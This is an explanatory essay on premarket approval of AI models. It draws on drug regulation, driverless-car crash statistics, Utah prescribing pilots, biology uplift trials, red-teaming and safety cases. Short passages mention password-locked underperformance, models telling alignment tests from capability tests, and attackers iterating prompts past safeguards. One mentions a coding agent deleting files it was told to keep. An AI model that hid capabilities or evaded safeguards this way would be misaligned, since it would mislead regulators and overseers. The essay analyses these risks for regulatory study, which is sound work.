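Salvador's scheme was written when developers released a new generation of models every one to two years. By 2026 the leading developers were releasing new versions every few months, so an agency that fully reviewed each one could fall permanently behind.

The FDA can already handle frequent updates to medical software through predetermined change control plans. A plan contains the changes the manufacturer intends to make, its methods for making and controlling them, and an assessment of their effects, according to the *Summary minutes* (2026) of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a British advisory body that has discussed adopting such plans more widely. Under a 2022 American law, once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

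The company behind the symptom checker might plan to retrain it every three months on new cases. In its plan, the company could commit to testing each new version on the same 2,000 cases, including 200 emergencies, and to releasing it only if it missed no more emergencies than the version the FDA reviewed. If the company wanted the program to prescribe drugs as well, it would have to apply again.

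Each update has to be compared with the version the FDA reviewed. If each update could miss one more emergency than the version before it, after ten updates the program could miss ten more than the FDA had accepted without breaking the plan.

These plans suit products whose makers know what they will change. They are harder to write for a general-purpose model, because developers often train a new version hoping it will do things the old one could not. A plan could still cover changes that make the model faster or repair a safeguard, if the new version scored below agreed limits on tests for dangerous abilities.

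Salvador proposes something similar for safety repairs. The developer would notify the agency and keep the model available while repeating some of the tests, with more tests for bigger changes. The British commissioners asked whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology, and agreed that regulators should consider how to build monitoring after sale into the plans.

### Approval in stages

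A regulator can also approve a product for a small, supervised group and widen the approval as evidence comes in. The British commission recommended this in September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the commission as saying that current approaches "were largely designed for products that are more static".

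The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a press release from the British medicines regulator, compares the proposed stages to learner drivers' L-plates. New models would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once they had proved safe and performed well in real use. According to HTN, the first users could be health-care providers that had shown they were ready to run AI safely. The government has promised a formal response.

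Utah is already trying a version of this in a pilot where an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

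Utah has not legally approved the service. Its 12-month contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides "regulatory mitigation only", meaning that the state relaxes certain rules for this one service without endorsing it. The AI office cannot grant such relief without the agency that regulates the profession, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

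In practice, the arrangement works much like premarket approval. Only licensed professionals can normally prescribe drugs, so Nolla could not begin until the state agreed. No similar ban applies to releasing a general chatbot, so a legislature would have to create one before a regulator could lift it in stages.

A patient count alone is a weak test, since a system could reach its 500th patient with a poor record. Another Utah pilot requires the AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

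Staged approval can also leave out people who expect to be consulted. In January 2026, Utah agreed to let a system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter objecting that it had learned of the agreement late. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), sent the next day, notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

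Utah's stages work because a bad acne prescription harms one patient, and a doctor can usually correct it. They would do little to prevent a disaster that a single malicious user could cause.

### Finding large training runs

A regulator can require approval only for models it knows exist. Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is very hard to build a new dam or nuclear reactor outside the rules. The largest training runs are also hard to hide, because they need tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. For this reason, Salvador rates secret training above the threshold as a "shallow" problem, one regulators can readily solve.

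President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Actual training runs at perhaps 40% of full speed, so it would take about 29 days. But a company could finish the same run in about three months on a cluster a third as large, which it would not have had to report under that rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

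Salvador's other tools would make it harder for developers to escape notice by staying small. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and regulators could require large customers to hold a licence, so that nobody could train half a model with one provider and half with another. Inspectors could audit big data centres, and chips could contain hardware that helps show what they are being used for.

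All of these methods become less effective as training gets cheaper. Salvador cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, the first trend cuts the cost by a factor of 64 and the second by a factor of 4, for a combined factor of 256. A model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would therefore cost about $600,000 in 2028. Salvador quotes a similar forecast of $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

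For detection, the number of chips matters more than the price. After six halvings, the 30,000-chip training run in the earlier example would need about 470 chips, few enough to attract little attention in an ordinary commercial data centre.

Lowering the threshold would bring such models back under the law, but the regulator would then have to watch a very large number of small companies. Salvador calls this a "deep" problem that needs much more research. For the same reason, the claim that secret training is easy to detect holds for the newest and largest models but not for cheaper models that copy their capabilities.

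### When a known developer cheats

Even when a regulator knows about a model, the developer can mislead it into granting approval. Volkswagen equipped 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. The company gave regulators false explanations until 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators the truth. Aviation regulators have also been misled. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of fraud over the certification of its 737 MAX.

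An AI developer could train a model to perform like a weaker one unless the prompt contained a secret password. It could also get one version approved and then run another, or quietly give its own engineers a copy of a new model as soon as training ended. Salvador considers unapproved deployment of this kind a deep problem. Possible defences include technical records that link a model to a particular training run, surprise inspections, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers.

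Salvador expects cheating to be rare because AI developers, like drug companies, will need approval again for their next product. Aircraft makers seek approval for new designs less often, which may explain why Boeing took the risk of cheating. The argument is weakest when a company uses a model secretly and internally, because a company that thinks a new model could put it permanently ahead of its rivals has less reason to worry about its next application.

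### Open weights cannot be recalled

A model that runs on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw than a drug, because the developer can switch it off, whereas patients may still have the drug at home. Salvador argues that a regulator with the power to order recalls is already "an approval regulator in all but name". That may be true for models that run on the developer's servers, but it is not true for open-weight models.

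In 1937 FDA inspectors found and recovered nearly all of the elixir. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If it is published online, anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download it in a little over two hours and then copy it as often as they like. A government could reduce ordinary use by ordering websites to remove the file and forbidding companies to use it, but it could not take the model away from a criminal who already had it.

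The decision before an open-weight release is therefore the regulator's last chance to block all access to the model. Salvador recommends that testers try to fine-tune such a model to do dangerous things, since users will be able to do the same. The regulator could also require the developer to offer online access to the model for several months before publishing the weights, so that problems that emerged in that time could still be corrected.

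### Foreign models and how long a refusal would last

The United States could ban the sale of unapproved foreign models, much as it bans unapproved foreign drugs. American hospitals, banks and cloud companies would probably obey, because they have licences and money to lose. An individual could still download the weights from a server abroad. A ban is therefore more useful against a faulty symptom checker, which reaches patients through a company, than against a model that helps a few people make a weapon.

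If a regulator refuses to approve a model, how long its abilities stay out of reach depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Salvador notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and that by late 2023 Mistral 7B outperformed it with only 7 billion. DeepMind had kept Gopher's weights private, while anyone could download Mistral 7B's. The lag in this case was two years at most, because a larger open-weight model could have matched Gopher sooner.

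If the lag is six months and the American government refuses a leading model in January, an open-weight model of similar ability might appear by July. Barring American companies from publishing weights would not prevent this if a foreign developer published the model. A review that took the 180 days the law allows for a new drug could end just as an equivalent model became free to download.

Refusing approval might keep a model's capabilities unavailable for somewhat longer than open-weight developers usually take to catch up. These developers can train on a public model's answers, but not on those of a model the government has kept off the market. A cheaper model with similar benchmark scores can also have weaknesses that the scores don't show.

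Supporters of a veto can also reply that even a temporary one would be worth having. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the most expensive models, which very few companies can afford to train. Salvador cites forecasts that training a single frontier model could cost $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. So even as existing abilities get cheaper, a regulator that watched those few companies could still expect to see most new dangers before they spread.

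The value of that time depends on how people use it and on what the danger is. Software companies can fix many security flaws in six months if someone tells them what to look for, but six months would probably be too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine against an engineered virus. If the government refuses to approve a model and nobody uses the time to prepare, the same danger could arrive later from a developer that never had to apply.

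## How much testing it takes to show that a harm is rare

Whatever stage a regulator chooses for its veto, the decision depends on test results, and tests are much better at measuring common harms than at ruling out rare ones. Drug trials are designed to measure common harms. Suppose a company gives a new arthritis drug to 1,500 patients and a placebo to another 1,500, and 60 people on the drug develop a stomach ulcer, against 30 on the placebo. The rates are 4% and 2%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. The FDA can weigh that added risk against the relief the drug brings.

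The trial can support this claim because doctors agree on what an ulcer is and the patients resemble the people who will take the drug. The trial assigns the placebo at random, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Ulcers are also common enough to count. Regulators know which harms to look for, too. Carpenter and Ezell note, for example, that the effects of cancer drugs on the heart have their own research field.

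### Counting fatal accidents

One of Tutt's sample standards sets a similar number. The maker of a self-driving car would have to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that the car is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Tutt based the figure on the risk of death on American roads in 2012. Because fatal accidents are so rare per mile, the simplest test is to drive the car a very long way without one.

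If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k accidents in m miles:

P(k) = (rm)ᵏ × e^(−rm) ÷ k!

Here rm is the expected number of accidents, and e is about 2.718. For k = 0 the formula reduces to e^(−rm). The tester wants a record so clean that a car with the forbidden accident rate would achieve it only 5% of the time:

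e^(−rm) = 0.05, so rm = ln 20 ≈ 3, and m ≈ 3 ÷ r

If r is 1.13 per 100 million miles, the car must cover about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12 years. If each car drove 10,000 miles a year, as a private car might, the test would take 265 years.

A car that is safer than required could easily fail this test. A car with half the permitted rate of fatal accidents would have only a 22% chance of completing 265 million miles without one, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate would have a 74% chance. A test that allowed one fatal accident would need about 420 million miles.

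*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made similar calculations from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It also estimated that it would take about 5 billion miles of driving to show that driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to cause about 55 deaths, and cars that were 20% safer about 44. A count that averages 44 can easily vary by 11 through luck, so a shorter test could not reliably tell the two apart.

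| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles, if none occurs | 3.7 million | 2 months |
| Fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, if none occurs | 265 million | 12 years |
| The same, if one occurs | 420 million | 19 years |
| The same, if two occur | 557 million | 25 years |
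| 20% fewer deaths than human drivers cause | 5 billion | 225 years |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, the driver-assistance company Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo based such estimates on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for a count of 44 but a great deal near zero, where the Poisson formula works better.

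Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish, before driverless cars went on sale, how often they would kill or injure people. At the time, the developer with the most autonomous driving had logged about 1.3 million miles, according to Automotive Fleet.

### What driverless fleets have since recorded

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. Luck cannot plausibly explain such a gap. At 95% confidence, a count of 3 is consistent with a true average of at most nearly 8 crashes over that distance, which would still be a reduction of about 87%.

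An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction, though for crashes in general. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles.

Waymo has driven more than 265 million miles, but its record does not show whether it meets Tutt's standard. Its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and if even one of those crashes was fatal, 265 million miles is too few. Results for a single city can prove very little. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers because it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance, so they would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

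The results also have limits. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and none of the five cities gets much snow. The comparison is with all local drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so a car could beat the average and still be worse than a careful driver. The miles come from successive software versions, so a regulator that treated each version as a new product would have to decide how much of the old record still counted.

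Driverless cars have therefore produced strong evidence of safety, but only because governments let them carry passengers before that evidence existed. Staged approval, as in Utah's pilots, lets regulators gather such evidence while limiting the harm. A company can get permission for a larger fleet once a small one has proved safe, and each early failure harms a few people at most.

### A million harmless answers

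The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose testers send it one million independently chosen prompts and get no harmful answer. The true rate could still be as high as three per million. If users send the model a billion prompts a day, it could give up to 3,000 harmful answers a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the testers would need to send three billion prompts without getting a harmful answer.

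Computers can run three billion prompts much faster than a fleet can drive 265 million miles. The harder problem is that the calculation rests on assumptions that can easily fail for a language model. One is that the prompts are independent. If the testers write 1,000 questions and have a program reword each one 1,000 times, they may learn little more than they would from 1,000 prompts, which can't rule out a failure rate of up to three per thousand. The testers must also recognise every harmful answer. If an automated grader misses half of them, the limit doubles from three per million to six.

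The test prompts also have to resemble what people will ask. Suppose the testers left out a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of real use, such as medical questions in a language they don't speak, and the model gives a harmful answer to 1% of those. The overall rate is then 100 per million, more than 30 times the supposed limit. A driverless taxi company can reduce this problem by staying in the cities where it has tested its cars. A general chatbot has no such boundary, and its users keep finding new things to do with it.

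Even a perfect sample of ordinary prompts would not represent users who search for weaknesses. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past the model's safeguards. A test of a million random prompts would have about a 90% chance of finding none of them. An attacker can run a program that tries variations until one works, then post the successful wording online for thousands of people to copy. The rate of harmful answers then depends on how hard people look for such prompts and how quickly they share them, neither of which the test measured. Self-driving cars face less of this problem, because traffic contains careless drivers but very few who deliberately look for a manoeuvre that will make a Waymo crash.

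An average rate is also a poor guide when a single event could be catastrophic. A company might tolerate 3,000 rude answers a day, but one answer that enables someone to start an epidemic would outweigh all of them. A regulator cannot wait for such events and count them. To show from experience alone that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 years without one.

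### When nobody knows the probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list what might happen but cannot put probabilities on it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a hurricane in Florida because it has records of many earlier storms. A regulator can imagine criminals using an AI model to shut down a power grid, but has no comparable record for estimating how likely that is.

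Experts can still offer forecasts, and governments often act on them, for example when preparing for wars, but forecasts are a weak basis for approving a product. When forecasts conflict, as two assessors' estimates of an epidemic could under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the law requires a developer to prove that a catastrophe is very unlikely, no amount of ordinary testing will be enough, and the regulator must refuse every model that might cause one. If the regulator accepts a lack of evidence of danger as sufficient, almost any model will pass.

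Carpenter and Ezell warn against imposing the strictest rule whenever someone can imagine a terrible outcome. They want regulators to consider both the danger and how people would respond to it. A flaw that would be disastrous if everyone ignored it might do little damage if software companies fixed it in a day.

Sometimes people cannot even list the possible outcomes, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, they were pleased that the gases, unlike the alternatives, were neither poisonous nor flammable. Scientists first suggested in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. A larger safety trial in 1930 would not have helped, because nobody knew to measure an effect on ozone. Carpenter and Ezell think that AI is unusually prone to such surprises, since more capable models may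 create new routes to harm.

In their view, approval regulation of frontier models faces two main obstacles. One is enforcing the testing requirements and the restrictions on development and release. The other, "perhaps most important", is that AI evaluation has little resembling the large samples and well-defined risks on which drug approval relies. Researchers have no established indicators of catastrophic risk, so even a regulator with complete power over developers might not know which test results should count against a model.

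This objection is much weaker for narrow products. If a symptom checker misses 30 of 1,000 emergencies in a test that resembles real use, its true miss rate is probably between 2% and 4%. A regulator can compare that with the miss rate of nurses on a telephone helpline. Carpenter and Ezell do not consider the problem permanent even for frontier models, since drug testing itself took decades to develop alongside pharmacology and statistics.

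### How drug regulators live with rare harms

Supporters of approval can reply that the FDA cannot rule out rare harms either. If 1,500 people take a drug in a trial and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. If a million patients later take the drug, up to 2,000 of them might suffer liver failure. The FDA approves drugs despite this uncertainty and relies on monitoring after they go on sale to find harms the trials missed.

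The agency also accepts surrogate end points, such as a smaller tumour or lower blood sugar in people with diabetes, without waiting for proof that patients live longer or are healthier. According to Carpenter and Ezell, in some areas of medicine it now approves most or all new drugs based on surrogates, although experts still argue about whether this is wise.

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors certain drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. When researchers tested the drugs in a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of them as on a placebo.

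Car testers can use substitutes too. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. He estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. This assumes that driverless cars have roughly the same mixture of mild and deadly crashes as human drivers. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, so the mixture has changed and the old ratio of deaths to crashes may no longer hold.

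For AI models, a regulator might count small failures, such as a coding agent deleting files it was told to keep, or use scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. Either could be a useful warning. But researchers check a medical surrogate by comparing it with what later happens to patients, and they have no series of AI catastrophes to compare these measures with. A low score might mean that a disaster is unlikely, or that the test measures the wrong thing.

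Monitoring after release has a similar limit. It can reveal that a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one user in 100,000, and the developer can correct the fault. But Carpenter and Ezell expect that building incident reporting for AI as standardised as medicine's will take considerable time and investment. They also concede that learning from experience may fail for the most severe risks, because the first serious event could create conditions that are hard to escape.

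## What safety tests of AI models can show

A developer applying for approval of a frontier model today would have no data on past catastrophes to submit. It could submit experiments on whether the model helps people do dangerous things, scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, and reports from experts who tried to misuse the model, along with a written argument that this evidence shows the model is adequately safe.

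### Uplift trials

The safety test most like a clinical trial is the uplift trial, in which researchers compare the results of people who use a model for a dangerous task, or a harmless imitation of one, with those of people who do the same task without it. Without the comparison group, researchers couldn't tell how much the model helped, because a determined person can already find plenty of laboratory advice online.

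The largest public trial in a working biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone received safety training and four hours of practice with LLMs before the assignment, but no lessons in laboratory technique.

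The tasks imitated the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants first did a warm-up with pipettes. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble two pieces of DNA to a given design, and produce an adeno-associated virus, a type not known to cause disease. Participants also had to measure RNA. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group they came from.

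Four of the 77 people with LLMs achieved this (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from LLMs cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to LLMs multiplying them by 2.6.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The LLM group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the work into 22 steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised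 that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered.

The main result is imprecise because the work was much harder than anyone had predicted. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

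A company applying for approval would have the harder job of showing that its model does not help much. Failing to detect an effect is not enough, since a small or careless trial will also fail to detect one. Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed with or without the model, and the regulator wants the company to rule out a doubling of that rate with 95% confidence. For an 80% chance of doing so, the company would need roughly 360 people in each group, nearly five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. It could run a smaller trial if the regulator accepted progress through the steps as the end point, but that would be a surrogate, since someone who gets further through a procedure may still never finish it.

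Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials without attracting attention, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But they also worked alone, could not study at home and had only eight weeks, which made it harder. The models ran without the safety filters that companies normally add, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what a member of the public would have got from them.

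### What a null result leaves open

A second trial of models from the same period produced a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without LLMs had also attempted four of the question sets, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, and novices with LLMs beat them on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

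This trial was smaller. Ten people without a science or engineering background tackled most of the question sets, and 47 people with such a background typically did one programming task each. But the two trials also measured different things, so sample size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Answering a question about growing cells takes knowledge, while growing them also takes clean technique and the ability to tell whether they look healthy. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

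The models also made mistakes that novices struggled to catch. In the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these errors, but Hong and colleagues suggest beginners may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. Zhang and colleagues found LLMs working alone often outscored the novices using them.

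A regulator would conclude that LLMs make amateurs far more capable if it saw only the computer trial, but that they make little difference if it saw only the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial is the better guide to the danger of an amateur making a virus, because it includes more of the work. But most evidence in a developer's file would resemble the computer trial, which is cheaper and faster to run.

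Both trials are also old by the standards of the field. Hong's participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only in August 2025. By the time the results came out in February 2026, companies had released newer models. A drug remains the same molecule after its trial, but the next AI model may be able to write the DNA sequences that its predecessor got wrong. That could be the step that was stopping most people. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

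Results showing uplift stay useful for longer than results showing none. Newer models are usually more capable, so if one generation clearly helps amateurs, a regulator can reasonably assume that the next will too unless the developer shows otherwise. A finding of no uplift needs repeating with each substantially better model, which would be expensive if every repeat took eight weeks and several hundred people.

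Companies' own trials have been much smaller. In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with reporting one. The company gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with a version of Claude that had its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Such a trial can reveal a very large effect on planning, but it does not test whether anyone could carry out the plan.

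### How a company decides that a model is dangerous

For most models, developers rely on tests of the model itself. They give it questions or tasks that would matter to someone building a weapon or attacking a network, and compare its score with an expert's or an earlier model's. They also use red-teaming, in which people try to misuse the model or get around its safeguards. Developers publish the results with the model in a document called a system card. The biological tests in one Anthropic system card include long virology tasks, tests of whether the model can evade the screening of DNA orders, an uplift trial, and red-teaming by experts.

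The company then has to decide from all those results whether the model has reached a given threshold. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, and kept biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use.

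These thresholds are written in words, and no test score corresponds exactly to replacing a rare expert. So the company has to decide which tests come closest, what score would be worrying and how much weight to give an expert who disagrees. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

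Sometimes the company decides by comparing a new model with an older one. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and applied safeguards it had already used for another model. Like the 510(k) route for medical devices, this saves work and is sensible if the older model was well understood. But any doubt about the old decision carries over to the new one, and the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 was a close call.

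OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as highly capable in biology and turned on the corresponding safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both deciding which precautions to take. A rough judgement is often good enough for that, because extra safeguards do relatively little harm if the danger turns out to be small. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would need stronger evidence, especially under an approval rule, which puts the burden of proof on the company.

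Red-teaming gives firmer evidence of danger than of safety. A tester who gets a model to produce a working attack has proved that the model can produce one. If nobody succeeds, the result covers only those testers, their methods and the time they had. A failed attempt is still useful evidence when the testers are better than most attackers. A regulator could require the developer to report how many people tried, for how long and with what access.

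### Best performance and reliable performance

A test score also depends on how many tries the model gets. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four close variations. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times and calculated how often a model would get all four variations right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

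The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 versions of a question right 85.8% of the time. The gap was much wider for the weakest models. They could almost always solve at least one version of a question, but one of them solved all 16 in fewer than a fifth of the sets.

The best models' mistakes were concentrated in certain questions, which they failed repeatedly, while they got most others right every time. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), and the actual figure is much higher. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from failures of visual perception. Clustered errors are encouraging for a regulator because testers can look for them and developers can warn users about them.

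The percentages are a poor measure of how models perform in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong, and most of the models they later scored were newer than that panel. Human testers also made mistakes, answering the original question in each set correctly 90.8% of the time.

Whether a regulator should focus on the best result a model can produce or the result it produces reliably depends on the danger. Someone trying to make a weapon can ask repeatedly and keep the best answer. If a model gives a usable answer to a difficult question one time in ten, twenty independent tries give an 88% chance of at least one usable answer. The attacker must still recognise that answer, which may be harder for a novice than for an expert.

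A single failure of a safeguard can be enough for an attacker to get a dangerous answer. If a safeguard blocks a dangerous request 99% of the time, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 independent tries is 63%. A developer could truthfully report that its model answers the dangerous question only 10% of the time and that its safeguard works 99% of the time, but these figures don't show how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. An approval agency would therefore have to specify the number of tries as well as the passing score.

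Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's *Notes* reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment (whether they behave as intended) from tests of their abilities.

### A safety case, step by step

No single test settles whether a model is safe, so some researchers want developers to submit a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and a proper safety case covers a system from early development until it goes out of use. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI and described four arguments a developer might make: that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it can be trusted even though it is capable of harm, or that trustworthy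 AI advisers consider it safe.

Recent work focuses on how to build such arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, so that a reader can see which evidence supports which claim.

Take a developer that wants to offer a model through its own servers. Its main claim is that the release will not more than double an amateur's chance of making a known pathogen. It offers two lines of support:

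1. **The model is too weak.** Even without safeguards, it would not double a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work. The evidence is an uplift trial.
2. **Controls would stop misuse.** The safeguards block dangerous requests, and nobody can avoid the safeguards by stealing the model. The evidence is a red-teaming exercise and a security audit.

Either line would be enough if it held. If the uplift trial had produced the same numbers as Hong's, the confidence interval would reach 2.62, so the evidence would not rule out a doubling and the first line would fail. It would hold if the developer claimed only that the model would not triple the chance, but the regulator would then have to decide whether a tripling was acceptable.

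The case now depends on the controls. Suppose expert testers spent 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without success. By the same arithmetic that applies to fatal car accidents, attackers of equal skill could still succeed up to three times per thousand hours. If criminals spent a total of 5,000 hours on it, up to 15 successes would be consistent with the test. The developer could strengthen this part of the case by showing that it would notice the attempts and close the accounts. If it published the weights, users could remove the safeguards, so this part would fail and the whole case would depend on the uplift trial.

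Even a convincing case that a model would no more than double an amateur's chance of success would not show how much risk it adds, because that depends on the chance without the model. If 100 amateurs try each year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, one will succeed about once a century, and doubling the chance raises that to about once every 50 years. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, doubling it raises the rate from about once every ten years to once every five. A regulator cannot learn from an uplift trial which starting chance is closer to the truth, or whether more people will try because of the model.

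A safety case shows exactly where the argument for a model's safety is weak, so the regulator can reject that step and ask for better evidence for it. A safety case does not supply evidence that the tests failed to provide.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which give the company's reasons for thinking its models' risks are acceptable. In May 2026, METR examined what one report said about the risks of AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic based its case partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI systems might speed up research before they could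 do the work by themselves.

METR agreed more with the next report it reviewed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The present arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can carry on despite such criticism. Premarket approval would require the company to satisfy the reviewer, or whoever the reviewer reported to, before releasing the model.

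### Who sees the evidence

Outside evaluators can only assess what a company lets them see. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

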